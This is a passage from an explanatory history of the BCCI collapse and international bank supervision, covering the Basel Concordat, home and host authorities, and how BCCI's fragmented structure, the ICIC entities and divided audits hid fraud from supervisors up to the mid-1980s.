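# The BCCI collapse and the consolidated supervision of cross-border institutions

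## How banks that crossed borders were supervised before 1991

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had charters in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, management in London and business in some seventy countries. Supervisors closed it in July 1991, after years of fraud in a group that none of them saw as a whole. Its collapse became the standard case for consolidated supervision, in which one authority supervises an entire banking group. That authority uses accounts that cancel out dealings between the group's companies, and can check those accounts and act on them. Central bankers from the main industrial countries had already endorsed consolidated supervision by 1979, and guidelines on who should supervise which part of an international bank dated from 1975.

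### Why states supervise banks

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice and lends most of the money for longer periods. Its capital is the money its owners have put in plus the profits they have left in the bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors do. A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts, and liquid if it can pay its debts as they fall due. A solvent bank can still run out of cash. Depositors can hardly judge either condition, so the state appoints a supervisor to grant licences, set capital requirements, collect regular financial reports and send in examiners.

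In *International co-operation in banking supervision* (1977), George Blunden, a Bank of England official, gave supervision two purposes, protecting depositors and protecting the banking system. The first was older, but he thought the second had become both harder and more necessary. Banks had come to fund themselves by borrowing from one another, so a default at a minor bank could bring down lenders that had no dealings with its customers. GAO's *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites an estimate of more than $900 billion in claims between banks on the international market at the end of 1981. Alexander (2003), in *The Basel Committee and Global Governance*, compares the problem to pollution because a bank keeps the profit from its risks while society bears part of the cost of a failure, so banks left to themselves take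 too much risk.

### Branches, subsidiaries and what each authority sees

A bank can expand abroad in two main ways, by opening a branch or by owning a subsidiary. A branch is legally part of the bank, so its debts are the bank's debts. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital and licence. If it fails, the law generally limits the parent's loss to what it invested, though the parent may pay more to protect its reputation. US banks had 131 foreign branches in 1960 and nearly 800 in 1980, by GAO's figures, and their foreign subsidiaries rose from 39 in 1964 to more than 900 in 1980.

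Two authorities have an interest in a bank's foreign office. The home authority is the supervisor of the country where the bank, or the group that owns it, has its charter. Official papers of the period call it the "parent authority". The host authority is the supervisor of the country where the foreign bank opens a branch or subsidiary.

The host authority could read the local office's ledgers and knew the local market, but it had no direct power over the parent bank, on which the local office might depend for cash and survival. The home authority could examine head office, but it learned about the foreign offices mostly from head office's reports, and secrecy laws abroad could hide the names of borrowers and depositors. Because banks could choose where to put their offices, supervisors feared what they called a "competition in laxity", in which banks moved business to lenient countries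 and stricter countries relaxed their own rules in response.

Holding companies add a further gap in supervision. A holding company's business is to own other companies, and it may have no banking licence itself. A holding company that controls a group of banks can therefore have no supervisor, even when each of the banks has one.

### How the same capital can count twice

Suppose a parent bank has capital of 100 and invests all of it in shares of a foreign subsidiary. Each bank also takes 900 in deposits from the public. The parent lends its 900 to outside borrowers, and the subsidiary lends 1,000, which is its deposits plus the 100 it received for its shares.

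Each bank now reports capital of 100 against assets of 1,000, a ratio of 10 per cent. The home authority reads only the parent's accounts and counts 100 of capital, and the host authority counts another 100 at the subsidiary. But outside shareholders put in only 100 in total. If the subsidiary's borrowers default on 100, its capital is gone and its shares are worthless. This wipes out the parent's capital too, because it was invested in those shares. Any further loss at either bank falls on depositors. The group as a whole has 100 of capital against 1,900 of outside loans, a ratio of about 5.3 per cent.

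If the parent then lends the subsidiary 200 and the subsidiary deposits the money with the parent, each gains an asset and a debt. The loan is the parent's asset and the subsidiary's debt, and the deposit is the subsidiary's asset and the parent's debt. Both balance sheets grow to 1,200, although no money has entered the group.

| | Parent alone | Subsidiary alone | The two added up | Consolidated group |
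|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to outside borrowers | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Shares in the subsidiary | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Deposits from the public | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Capital | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Total assets before the internal loan | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Total assets after the internal loan | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 1,900 |

The internal loan inflates the totals and leaves each bank holding a claim whose value depends on the other bank's soundness. An authority that sees only one bank's books cannot judge that value. Consolidation removes both the shares and the loan, leaving what the group owes to outsiders and what outsiders owe to it. It also adds together loans that several offices have made to the same borrower or country, which may look modest at each office.

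Supervisors knew that consolidation had limits. They disagreed on whether a parent that owned 60 per cent of a subsidiary should count all of it or only 60 per cent. Stakes below half were harder still. GAO describes the German bank Schröder, Münchmeyer, Hengst, which became insolvent after lending too much to a single group of companies. Much of that lending went through a subsidiary in which the bank held only a minority stake, so under German standards it did not count as the bank's own. Consolidated accounts can also make a group look stronger than it is, because they add up assets that may not be available to every part of the group. Exchange controls can trap money in one country, and a parent can decline to rescue a subsidiary. For that reason, the supervisors' own guidance was to keep examining each bank separately as well.

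### Herstatt and the Basel Committee

Bank supervisors from the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had been meeting informally since 1972, according to GAO. Two years later the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a fairly small German bank, led the other main industrial countries to take up similar work. On 26 June 1974 the German supervisor withdrew the licence of Herstatt, then the country's 35th largest bank, after it lost heavily in foreign exchange trading. Banking hours had ended in Germany but not in New York. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks and did not receive the dollars they were due in New York in return.

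The damage spread well beyond those banks, as Norman (2015) shows in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*. New York banks held back payments until the accounts concerned held enough money, which nearly froze the clearing system. On two or three consecutive days, clearing ran until one in the morning. From 1 July the New York clearing banks allowed one another to recall a payment on the morning after sending it, so international payments took a day to become final. In mid-July the London bank Schroders told the Bank of England that raising six-month deposits, which had taken five minutes, now took about half a day.

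At the end of 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, the leading industrial countries, set up a committee of supervisors. It met at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel and became known as the Basel Committee. Twelve countries took part, including Luxembourg, and Blunden was the first chairman. According to Goodhart (2011), in *External and foreign exchange issues*, the governors were more worried about Herstatt, the turmoil in currency markets and whether international capital flows could last than about how home and host authorities should divide their work. They asked the Committee to look for ways to get early warning of trouble.

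The Committee soon decided against setting up its own international warning system, which would have duplicated national reporting and conflicted with the law in many countries. Blunden also ruled out a supranational supervisor, since no government would give up control of its banking system. The Committee relied instead on personal contact between officials, who could pass on unconfirmed worries in confidence because they knew one another. Blunden was pleased with the first practical test, in 1976, when supervisors from four countries dealt smoothly with the collapse of a group around the Banque pour l'Amérique du Sud. But the group was small, and the supervisors already knew each other from Basel.

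### The Concordat of 1975

In September 1975 the Committee agreed on a short paper, later known as the Concordat, about the supervision of banks' foreign offices. Its basic aim was that no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision, and it added that this supervision should be adequate by the standards of both home and host authorities. The Committee did not make the paper public until March 1981. Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981), a collection of conference papers from Perugia, reprints the text.

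The Committee divided supervision by type of office and type of risk. The host authority had primary responsibility for liquidity, since only a local supervisor could follow it from day to day. The home authority was responsible for the solvency of branches, because a branch's solvency cannot be separated from that of its bank. For a subsidiary, the host authority had primary responsibility for solvency, and the home authority only had to take account of the parent's moral commitment to support the subsidiary. In the example above, this means that one authority supervises the first 100 of capital and another supervises the second.

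The Committee also asked governments to let supervisors exchange reports and inspect their own banks' offices abroad, and acknowledged that secrecy laws often prevented this. It foresaw that an office might count as a bank in one country and not in the other, but did not tell supervisors what to do about it.

Consolidated supervision came a few years later in response to the split over subsidiaries. In June 1979 the president of the Bank for International Settlements wrote to the supervisors of the Group of Ten and Switzerland, on behalf of the governors, asking them to move towards it. Progress was uneven. The European Commission's notes on a draft law, in the same Ente Luigi Einaudi collection, list Italy, Luxembourg, Germany and Greece as having no provision for it, while Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom already made extensive use of consolidated information.

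### Banco Ambrosiano and the revision of 1983

The next failure involved Italy and Luxembourg, both on the Commission's list. The Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed in 1982, along with a Luxembourg subsidiary called Banco Ambrosiano Holdings. Neither government accepted responsibility for the subsidiary. GAO explains that this was partly because it was technically a holding company and not a bank, so neither country supervised it. The Committee had foreseen this gap in definitions in 1975.

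The governors asked for a revision and approved it in May 1983. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) gave home and host authorities joint responsibility for the solvency of subsidiaries, and gave the home authority a general duty to supervise the group's worldwide business on a consolidated basis. The revision kept the two principles of 1975, that no office should escape supervision and that supervision should be adequate. It expanded on the second by saying that each authority should assess whether the other was able to do its part.

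The recommendations on holding companies depended on the company's place in the group. If a bank headed the group and owned a holding company, the bank's home authority should ensure that the holding company and its subsidiaries were adequately supervised, or else forbid the arrangement. If a holding company headed the group and owned banks in different countries, the supervisors of those banks should "endeavour to coordinate" their work. The Committee named no lead authority for this second kind of group, which included BCCI, whose Luxembourg holding company owned separately chartered banks.

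For weak supervision, the Committee gave each side a remedy against the other:

- If the host authority's supervision was inadequate, the home authority should extend its own as far as practicable, or be prepared to discourage the bank from keeping the office.
- If the home authority's supervision was inadequate or did not exist, the host authority should discourage the bank from operating there, or forbid it where the law allowed. It could instead impose special conditions on the office.

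Two months earlier, the Basel Committee's *Authorisation Procedures for Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) had dealt with licensing. It discussed banks chartered in one country that do most or all of their business elsewhere, which makes it unclear who has the main responsibility for supervising them. The Committee saw no major problem if the chartering country supervised the bank on a consolidated basis, or at least received regular and adequate information about its foreign business. Otherwise, the Committee said, the host authority should treat the applicant like any other bank with inadequate supervision at home, and refuse it or set conditions.

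These arrangements relied on officials in one country judging the quality of supervision in another, which the supervisors GAO interviewed found difficult. An agency with broad powers on paper might be ineffective in practice, and calling it inadequate could cause diplomatic trouble. Some countries also had a tradition of admitting foreign banks, or laws that did not let them refuse a bank because its home supervision was inadequate. The Basel Committee did not define "adequate", and several members thought that minimum standards would exceed its authority or infringe national sovereignty.

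### Guidance without legal force

The Concordat was not binding, so a supervisor who ignored it broke no rule. The Basel Committee described its principles as "recommended guidelines of best practices", which members undertook to work towards "according to the means available to them". The Committee decided by consensus and had no power to change a member's laws. Supervisors from nearly 100 countries endorsed the revised text in Rome in 1984, but one American member of the Committee told GAO that some of them had reservations. The approach was defensible, because a stricter text would have needed treaties and legislation in every country and might never have appeared.

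In the European Economic Community, a directive of June 1983 required member states to supervise their banks on a consolidated basis by July 1985, including majority-owned subsidiaries abroad, and to remove legal obstacles to the necessary exchange of information. The Commission had kept its draft simple to get it adopted quickly, and the draft applied only to groups headed by a bank. The Commission explained in its notes that the rules would not apply if a holding company directly owned several banks.

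In April 1990, the Basel Committee made its last addition to the Concordat before BCCI's closure, a supplement titled *Information Flows Between Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1990). The supplement explained why supervisors who had agreed to keep in touch often did not. Host authorities were short of staff and unsure what the home authority would want to know. Home authorities saw little reason to ask about a small office that was causing no concern. Yet a problem too small to show in the consolidated figures could grow into a serious loss, and the host authority was often better placed to notice it.

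So the Committee recommended that a host authority check that the home authority had no objection before granting a licence, and report material problems to it without waiting for a request. Home authorities should be ready to confide in hosts about a bank in difficulty. Every new foreign office should normally have an external auditor, preferably the firm that audited the parent, since in some places the audit might be the only independent check. The Committee also admitted that banks "of doubtful standing" still found it too easy to open offices in some countries. These recommendations, too, were best practice and not legal requirements. Where a country's secrecy law hindered the exchange of information, the Committee could only urge that country to amend it.

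## How BCCI was divided among countries and what the division hid

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI in 1972 with money from Middle Eastern investors and Bank of America, and ran it with his deputy, Swaleh Naqvi. The boundaries between its companies determined what each supervisor and auditor could examine, but BCCI's staff largely ignored those boundaries. *BCCI's Criminality*, a chapter of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1992 report on the bank, quotes BCCI's liquidators, who found that the group had in many respects operated as a single entity, without making clear which company was responsible for a given transaction.

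### The companies and the head office

On paper, the group looked like this:

- BCCI Holdings, a Luxembourg holding company, stood at the top.
  - BCCI SA, a bank with a Luxembourg charter, had 47 branches in 13 countries, including the United Kingdom.
  - BCCI Overseas, a bank with a Cayman Islands charter, had 63 branches in 28 countries.
  - Other subsidiaries and affiliates, among them a separate bank in Hong Kong, had 255 offices in 28 countries.
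- ICIC, a cluster of Cayman companies, stood outside the group, although BCCI's managers controlled it.

The office counts come from a Treasury minister's speech in Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, and total 365 offices in 69 countries. *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI* (Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor, 1991), testimony that three Federal Reserve officials gave Congress two months after the closure, also gives 69 countries. It puts total assets at about $20 billion, which made BCCI roughly the 200th largest bank in the world. Other sources count up to 78 countries, and the minister put assets at $16 billion at the closure, down from a peak of $23.5 billion. The Federal Reserve's figures are the best to use, since the separate British count of offices supports them.

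The Hong Kong bank, which owned a finance company, was a direct subsidiary of the Luxembourg holding company, according to the Hong Kong Commissioner of Banking's *Report by the Commissioner of Banking to HE the Governor* (1991). It was therefore a sister company of the two main banks, and neither was responsible for it. From April 1990 the ruling family and government of Abu Dhabi owned 77 per cent of the holding company, up from about 30 per cent.

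BCCI did little business in Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands. Its real head office was at 100 Leadenhall Street in the City of London, and it held more local deposits in the United Kingdom than anywhere else. Yet the British offices were legally branches of BCCI SA, as a minister told the House of Lords three days after the closure (Hansard, 1991). Under the Concordat, the Bank of England was therefore only the host authority, even though the whole group was managed from London.

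### ICIC, the bank within the bank

About a dozen companies, funds and trusts used the initials ICIC, most often for International Credit and Investment Company. ICIC Overseas, an offshore bank dating from 1976 and owned by ICIC Holdings, dealt in BCCI's shares and served its shareholders. ICIC Holdings also gave BCCI shares to a charitable foundation and a staff benefit fund. ICIC entities held two-thirds of the Banque de Commerce et Placements (BCP), a Swiss bank that BCCI secretly controlled. In 1987 BCCI's managers added a company at the top, whose stated beneficiaries were "mankind at large".

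Letters and payment orders usually mentioned only "ICIC", and senior managers decided which entity to credit or debit. The Cayman liquidators concluded that ICIC was little more than a post office box. It was a booking centre, a place to record transactions that BCCI staff had arranged and approved elsewhere.

ICIC was useful to BCCI because it did not count as part of the group. BCCI could move a bad loan to ICIC, or receive money from it, and record the transaction as business with an outsider. When loans to Mohammed Hammoud, one of BCCI's front men, fell into arrears, BCCI transferred them to ICIC. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee found that ICIC had made $290 million in loans and had apparently lost all but about $25 million.

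About $93.5 million of those loans paid for shares in BCCI itself. If a bank lends someone 100 to buy 100 of its new shares, it records a loan of 100 and capital of 100, although nobody has put in any money. If the bank passes the money through an apparently independent company, its accounts do not show that it financed its own shares. In December 1984 one shareholder of record, Wabel Pharaon, confirmed in a letter to ICIC that he held his BCCI shares only as a nominee, someone who holds shares in their own name for a hidden owner.

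BCCI's managers told their auditors, Price Waterhouse, that ICIC Holdings was a dormant shell. The Independent reported that an informant pointed the firm to ICIC Holdings, which turned out to be an active company with substantial losses. Price Waterhouse did not audit ICIC in detail until 1991. A British disciplinary body later fined the firm £150,000, plus £825,000 in costs, because its Cayman office had not properly disclosed the link between BCCI and ICIC in its audits for 1987 to 1989, according to Accountancy Age's *BCCI* (2006). In a second Accountancy Age article, also titled *BCCI*, the firm replied that BCCI had deceived it, and that the investigators had not found that it should have judged the accounts to fall short of a true and fair view.

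### What each authority could see

The Federal Reserve's testimony and *The Regulators*, a chapter of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report, explain how each authority understood its job.

| Authority | What it could examine | What it left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | BCCI SA, but not the holding company, because Luxembourg law exempted holding companies from supervision | The group's worldwide business, which BCCI ran from London |
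| Cayman Islands | BCCI Overseas and the ICIC companies, in principle | Nearly everything, since light regulation was what attracted banks there |
| Bank of England | The British branches of BCCI SA | The soundness of the bank as a whole, which it considered a matter for Luxembourg and the Caymans |
| US state supervisors | BCCI's agencies, offices that could not take deposits from US residents | BCCI's business abroad |
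| Federal Reserve | The same agencies, but the law told it to rely on the states' examinations where possible | Licensing and routine supervision of the agencies |

The Luxembourg supervisor exercised some oversight of BCCI but did not supervise the group on a consolidated basis. In 1985 it heard rumours of losses in options trading and made BCCI commission an audited review, so the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's statement that Luxembourg "did not regulate" BCCI is too strong. After the review, Luxembourg told other supervisors that it was unhappy to be responsible for a bank whose headquarters were really in London.

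British law made it easier for the Bank of England to defer to Luxembourg. A clause of the Banking Act 1979 effectively allowed it to accept a foreign authorisation as grounds for licensing a bank already operating in Britain. The Bank of England had enough doubts about BCCI to give it only the lower of two grades of licence, that of a licensed deposit taker. This limited what BCCI could do in Britain but gave the Bank of England no new information about the rest of the group. Hong Kong's supervisor oversaw a bank with its own capital and licence, but that bank's parent was in Luxembourg and other authorities supervised its largest sister companies.

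### Two auditors, each with half the books

Until 1987 BCCI also divided its external audit, which might otherwise have filled these gaps, since supervisors in many countries relied on auditors for information. Ernst & Whinney at first audited the holding company, BCCI SA and most of the smaller companies. Price Waterhouse audited BCCI Overseas from its formation in 1975. By 1986 Ernst & Whinney audited 12 of the group's companies and Price Waterhouse audited 19.

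Neither Ernst & Whinney, which audited BCCI SA, nor Price Waterhouse, which audited BCCI Overseas, had the right to audit the whole group. *The BCCI Affair*, the full Senate report (Kerry and Brown, 1992), calls this division a significant means of hiding fraud in the early years and says that neither firm objected to it for more than a decade. Masihur Rahman, BCCI's chief financial officer, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that when two companies in a group deal with each other, anyone who does not know both companies' positions could get only "half a picture". For example, if BCCI SA recorded a claim on BCCI Overseas, Ernst & Whinney could see the claim, but Price Waterhouse held the evidence on whether BCCI Overseas could pay.

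The split audit ended because of losses that came to light in 1985 and 1986 in the treasury of BCCI Overseas, which Price Waterhouse audited. Ernst & Whinney, the holding company's auditor, first heard of the losses on 13 February 1986. In May it told BCCI that it would resign unless it received the whole audit and BCCI improved its management and records. It resigned after months of talks. Price Waterhouse was the sole auditor from 1987, twelve years after the two firms began to divide the work.

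Even then, BCCI's auditors shared the Price Waterhouse name but belonged to national partnerships that were separate legal entities. The British partnership signed the group accounts, using written summaries from partnerships elsewhere. The American partnership later said it knew nothing of BCCI's business abroad. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee found no evidence that the British partners had ever told the American partnership about BCCI's secret ownership of American banks.

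The Cayman audit of April 1986 shows how little auditors could learn from one office's books. The auditors found loans booked under numbers instead of names, and for most of them nobody in the Cayman office could correctly identify the borrower or the officer elsewhere who was monitoring the loan. The people who understood these loans worked in a different office from the one that recorded them. Auditors in other countries had meanwhile asked the Cayman auditors to review loans for which they had no documents. Price Waterhouse recommended a private register of names and repeated a number of its recommendations in later years, but it continued to approve the accounts.

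### How the treasury losses disappeared

According to Rahman, BCCI's treasury, which invested the bank's spare cash, took upfront payments on contracts that might later require it to pay out. It booked these payments as profit when it should have set them aside to cover the possible payouts. When the contracts lost money, it entered into larger ones and used the new payments to cover the old losses. BCCI's board had limited this exposure to $1 billion, but by the autumn of 1985 it had reached $11 billion.

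BCCI then had to recognise a loss of about $500 million, which was roughly its entire capital. Charged in full, the loss would have left BCCI with nothing to absorb any others. BCCI and Price Waterhouse reduced the damage in two steps:

1. They moved $150 million from an ICIC staff fund to BCCI to cover part of the loss, which left $350 million.
2. They spread the $350 million over three years. If they divided it equally, each year bore about $117 million.

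On these figures, BCCI would have shown about $383 million of capital after the first year's charge, when it actually had almost none. The $150 million entry was false because the money could reduce the loss only if it came from outside the group. Price Waterhouse concluded in 1991 that BCCI effectively controlled ICIC. The staff benefit fund was created with a gift of BCCI shares and also held shares in BCCI's secret Swiss affiliate.

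A consolidated check would have exposed this entry. An auditor with access to both sets of books would have drawn up a single balance sheet for BCCI and ICIC on the same date and traced every payment between them to cash from an outside source. The $150 million would then have cancelled out as a transfer within the group, and the loss would have returned to $500 million. ICIC's records were poor, and by 1991 Price Waterhouse had found many of them missing, incomplete or false. But if the auditor could not reconcile the two sets of books, that alone would have been a reason not to sign the accounts. The check would not have reversed the second step, which Price Waterhouse had openly agreed to.

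BCCI also gave a false account of when the losses arose. It blamed Ziauddin Akbar, the head of its treasury, for a single bad year of trading, and dismissed him. Price Waterhouse accepted this account in 1986 and attributed the missing records to incompetence. In 1991 the firm concluded that the treasury had been losing money and inventing profits from 1977 to 1985. It estimated the losses at $600 million to $700 million, or nearly $1 billion including the cost of funding them. Akbar told colleagues in 1988 that he had agreed to be the scapegoat so that the auditors would not look further back.

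### Deposits that BCCI left off its books

The staff who took over the treasury's problems now had to hide old losses as well as new bad loans. They did this partly by leaving deposits unrecorded. Suppose a customer deposits 10 and the bank enters the cash as repayment of a worthless loan of 10. The loan disappears from the books and the debt to the depositor never appears on them, so the bank's capital looks 10 higher than it is. Price Waterhouse investigated unrecorded deposits of about $600 million at BCCI.

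Misusing a deposit goes unnoticed only as long as the depositor does not ask for the money or check the balance. Some of BCCI's largest depositors had given Abedi wide control of their money. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Abu Dhabi*, Abu Dhabi's ruling family and government placed billions of dollars with BCCI and ICIC and gave Abedi the right to manage it, along with a power of attorney to act for the ruler. The funds that Price Waterhouse listed as misused by staff included money that BCCI and ICIC managed for a few prominent people who were also shareholders. Staff also sold customers' certificates of deposit without telling them, and took out loans in other people's names without their knowledge.

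BCCI used its affiliates to hide the resulting gaps. It routed money through ICIC, BCP and a Kuwaiti finance company shortly before it closed its books or the auditors asked for confirmation of balances, and often reversed the transfers afterwards. Some payments through BCP carried the instruction "PAY WITHOUT MENTIONING OUR NAME".

### The Gokal loans

The Gokal brothers owned the Gulf Group, a shipping business that was BCCI's largest borrower. Abedi had known the family since the 1960s. Price Waterhouse's audit for 1987 put BCCI's lending to the group at $318 million, or 23 per cent of its capital base. Banks conventionally kept loans to any one customer below 10 per cent of capital.

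The loans were already in poor condition. Exposure was rising every year, repayments were below expectations, and BCCI probably could not enforce its claims on the collateral. The auditors wrote that BCCI's allocation of cash to some of the Gokal accounts appeared arbitrary. A bank that chooses which account receives a payment can make each loan look active in turn. The auditors could not tell from the entries how any particular loan was performing, but BCCI promised to improve its records, so they did not make it set money aside for losses on the loans.

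When BCCI collapsed, the Gokals' Gulf Group owed it about $1.2 billion through some 700 offshore companies. Part of the increase since 1987 may have been new lending. But in 1991 Price Waterhouse wrote that BCCI had routed money through so many affiliates and outside banks that it was hard to establish what some major customers owed. Even consolidated accounts would have shown the Gulf Group's total debt only if someone knew which companies belonged to the Gokals.

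### First American and the other American banks

BCCI could not openly buy an American bank, because the Federal Reserve would have objected. In late 1977 and early 1978, BCCI bought about 20 per cent of the voting shares of Financial General Bankshares, a Washington company that owned banks in several states. It said it was acting for four clients, none of whom held more than 5 per cent. The US securities regulator sued the investors for buying as an undeclared group, and they settled by agreeing to offer to buy the whole company.

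Three of the four, along with eleven new investors, formed Credit and Commerce American Holdings (CCAH) in the Netherlands Antilles to make the purchase. The Federal Reserve suspected that BCCI was behind CCAH and called the main shareholders to a hearing. The largest shareholder, Kamal Adham, a former head of Saudi intelligence, assured it that none of them would serve as "a cover for somebody else". Their lawyers said that BCCI would neither own shares nor finance the purchase. The investors were rich enough to make this plausible, and their banks and accountants provided supporting documents. The Federal Reserve approved the purchase in August 1981. CCAH completed it in April 1982 and renamed the company First American.

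The assurances were false. Corrigan and colleagues describe how BCCI acquired the shares in its customers' names:

1. BCCI lent a customer money against CCAH shares, and the shareholder register listed the customer as their owner.
2. A secret side agreement released the customer from repaying the loan or paying interest on it.
3. The same agreement let BCCI sell the shares and keep the profit, and gave the customer a fee and protection against loss.

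Some of these arrangements ran through ICIC. In February 1985 Faisal al Fulaij, a CCAH shareholder, confirmed in a letter that ICIC was entitled to all profits on his shares and would bear all losses. In 1987 a BCCI officer wrote to tell Adham that Adham was not liable for any loans in his name on ICIC's books.

The documents were held in different countries, so no single set of records revealed the arrangement. CCAH's registers in the United States and the Netherlands Antilles listed the investors as owners and showed no claim by BCCI. BCCI's most senior managers kept the side agreements outside the United States, in files that the Federal Reserve understood to be closed to the auditors. In late 1989 the Luxembourg supervisor knew that BCCI had lent to some CCAH shareholders, but not when or for what purpose. The supervisor in the Cayman Islands, home to ICIC, told the Federal Reserve that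 it had no relevant records.

The loans also helped to hide BCCI's losses. They were worthless because the borrowers never had to repay them, but BCCI carried them as assets. When interest went unpaid, BCCI added it to the debt or made further loans to cover it. Federal Reserve investigators concluded that BCCI had created hundreds of millions of dollars in fictitious assets in this way. By December 1990, BCCI had more than $1 billion in loans secured on CCAH shares, and the borrowers were not servicing them. Price Waterhouse had found in its 1987 audit that many of Adham's shares were also collateral for BCCI's loans to other people.

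BCCI acquired its interests in three more American institutions through the Saudi businessman Ghaith Pharaon. It bought Independence Bank in California in 1985 and gained control of shares in CenTrust Savings Bank in Miami in 1988 and 1989. It also took a substantial interest in the National Bank of Georgia during the 1980s. First American bought that bank in 1987 with money that the Federal Reserve believed came from BCCI. Supervisors who examined any one of these banks would have found a named owner who seemed rich enough to have bought his shares himself, and no sign of BCCI in the share register.

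### What needed the structure and what needed only dishonest staff

Much of the fraud could have happened in a bank with one charter and one supervisor. Staff at any bank can leave a deposit unrecorded, invent a loan or persuade a borrower to sign a false confirmation. Consolidated accounts do not reveal a deposit that no part of the group recorded, so an examiner has to find it by asking depositors directly or by following the cash.

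Even the failure to detect the treasury losses is hard to attribute entirely to BCCI's complexity, because the losses arose in a single company, BCCI Overseas, which Price Waterhouse had audited since 1975. Rahman blamed the auditors, arguing that a few people had carried out the fraud in the Cayman office "in an amateurish way" and that most of the fictitious loans were obvious. Price Waterhouse answered that even a good audit may miss a sophisticated fraud when top management colludes with outsiders. Both had reputations to protect, since Rahman had assembled the group accounts that the auditors approved. The numbered loans and missing files of 1986 support Rahman's view, at least on whether the auditors had enough reason to investigate further.

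The structure helped BCCI hide the results of the fraud. A bank with one charter and one auditor would have had to keep its bad loans and losses in books that the same people examined every year. BCCI could move them to ICIC, shift money between companies around the reporting date, and keep a loan file in one country and the matching share register in another. Secrecy laws in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands made these arrangements harder for outsiders to trace. Authorities with questions often had to ask another authority that did not have the answer.

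Events after 1987 suggest that the most important of these gaps was in how the group was defined. BCCI then had a single auditor for the group, and from 1988 a supervisory college as well, but the fraud went on for years. This was partly because Price Waterhouse was slow to act on what it found, and partly because ICIC remained outside the group accounts. An auditor who consolidated every official BCCI company would still have missed ICIC. For a consolidated check to work, someone had to define the group by who controlled each company rather than by the group's own list of subsidiaries.

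### Why Abedi built it this way

Abedi presented BCCI as an international bank that belonged to no single country. He had built United Bank in Pakistan, which the government nationalised in 1974, so he had reason not to want one state to control his next bank. When Western supervisors resisted BCCI, he sometimes blamed contempt for a Pakistani and Third World bank. New recruits heard that ICIC was a "parallel organization" that would hold shares for the founding group. Price Waterhouse later gave a sympathetic account of the false profits, in which BCCI's managers believed they had to show a profit every year because the bank had no central bank to rescue it and faced hostility from other banks.

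These reasons could explain one foreign charter, and perhaps two. Rahman said that BCCI SA served mostly Europe and the Middle East and BCCI Overseas mostly the Third World, which is an ordinary way to organise a bank. But the reasons do not explain why neither auditor could see the whole group, or why managers described ICIC Holdings as dormant when it was active. One officer also recalled Abedi saying that only the laws of nature were permanent and that "we can always work in and around the laws", which does not support an innocent explanation.

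American officials concluded that BCCI had deliberately set up the structure to avoid supervision of the bank as a whole. Robert Mueller, who led the Justice Department's investigation, told Congress so in October 1991. John Heimann had seen the danger about fifteen years earlier, when he was New York State's chief bank supervisor. A young Pakistani with little money of his own had applied to buy a local bank with BCCI's backing. Heimann found that BCCI had two auditors, no central regulator and no consolidated financial report. He decided that nobody could determine its true financial condition, and stopped the application.

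## What the supervisors knew and why they closed the bank only in July 1991

After Heimann stopped the application in New York, BCCI tried to buy a second bank there through another front man, and Abedi came to plead his case in person. Heimann did not change his mind. The bank's opacity was enough reason to refuse it, even without evidence of fraud. The Bank of England granted BCCI a licence in 1980, although it had the same ground for refusing.

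### The licence of 1980

BCCI had four British offices in 1973 and 45 in 1977. In 1978 the Bank of England stopped it from opening more, hoping to make its business easier to follow, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In June 1980 the Bank of England nevertheless licensed BCCI SA to take deposits, using the clause on foreign authorisations, which covered only banks whose principal place of business was abroad. BCCI SA's principal place of business was by then in Britain, according to *Three Rivers District Council v. Bank of England* (2001), a House of Lords judgment in the suit BCCI's creditors brought against the Bank of England. Even Lord Millett, one of two judges who wanted to dismiss the suit, accepted that the Bank of England had no right to rely on Luxembourg.

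Lord Justice Bingham, whom the government appointed in July 1991 to investigate the supervision of BCCI, took a stricter view. He wrote that the Bank of England was "not only entitled but obliged to refuse a licence" if a group's structure prevented the Bank from finding out how the group did business. Hansard records an MP reading the passage to the House of Commons.

Refusing BCCI a licence would have been a drastic step. The bank was profitable, its auditors had not qualified its accounts, and nobody had concrete evidence of malpractice. Lord Millett thought that refusal would have closed the British business, and very likely the rest of the group, with almost certain losses for depositors. Lord Hobhouse, the other dissenting judge, wrote that officials feared they would look silly if they objected and would lose if BCCI appealed. But they did not take the other option of granting a licence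 with strict conditions.

By July 1983 the officials were worried enough to write to the Governor and his deputy. They called the position "unacceptable" because BCCI's administrative centre was in Britain and Luxembourg had admitted it no longer had the resources to supervise the group. The Bank of England tried to make BCCI incorporate in Britain, which would have made the Bank the home authority, but Abedi refused. The Independent dates the refusal to 1982, while a speaker in the Commons debate dated it to 1984. Bingham was surprised that nobody brought in the Governor or Deputy Governor to press Abedi, since the Bank of England traditionally got its way with banks through such informal pressure.

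### Luxembourg's proposal and the visit of December 1985

In 1985 the Luxembourg supervisor made a similar proposal, suggesting that the Bank of England require BCCI to set up a separate British company so that the Bank of England could become the lead supervisor. This time the Bank of England discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, one of its executive directors, later explained to a parliamentary committee: "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate."

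Quinn's reasoning made sense only from the Bank of England's point of view, because a lead supervisor would have had to answer for a group it did not understand, with much of its business in countries where British officials had no powers. But the Bank of England was best placed to examine BCCI, because the managers and many of the records were in London. If it could not supervise the group, Luxembourg certainly could not, so Quinn's argument was a reason to stop BCCI from taking deposits in Britain.

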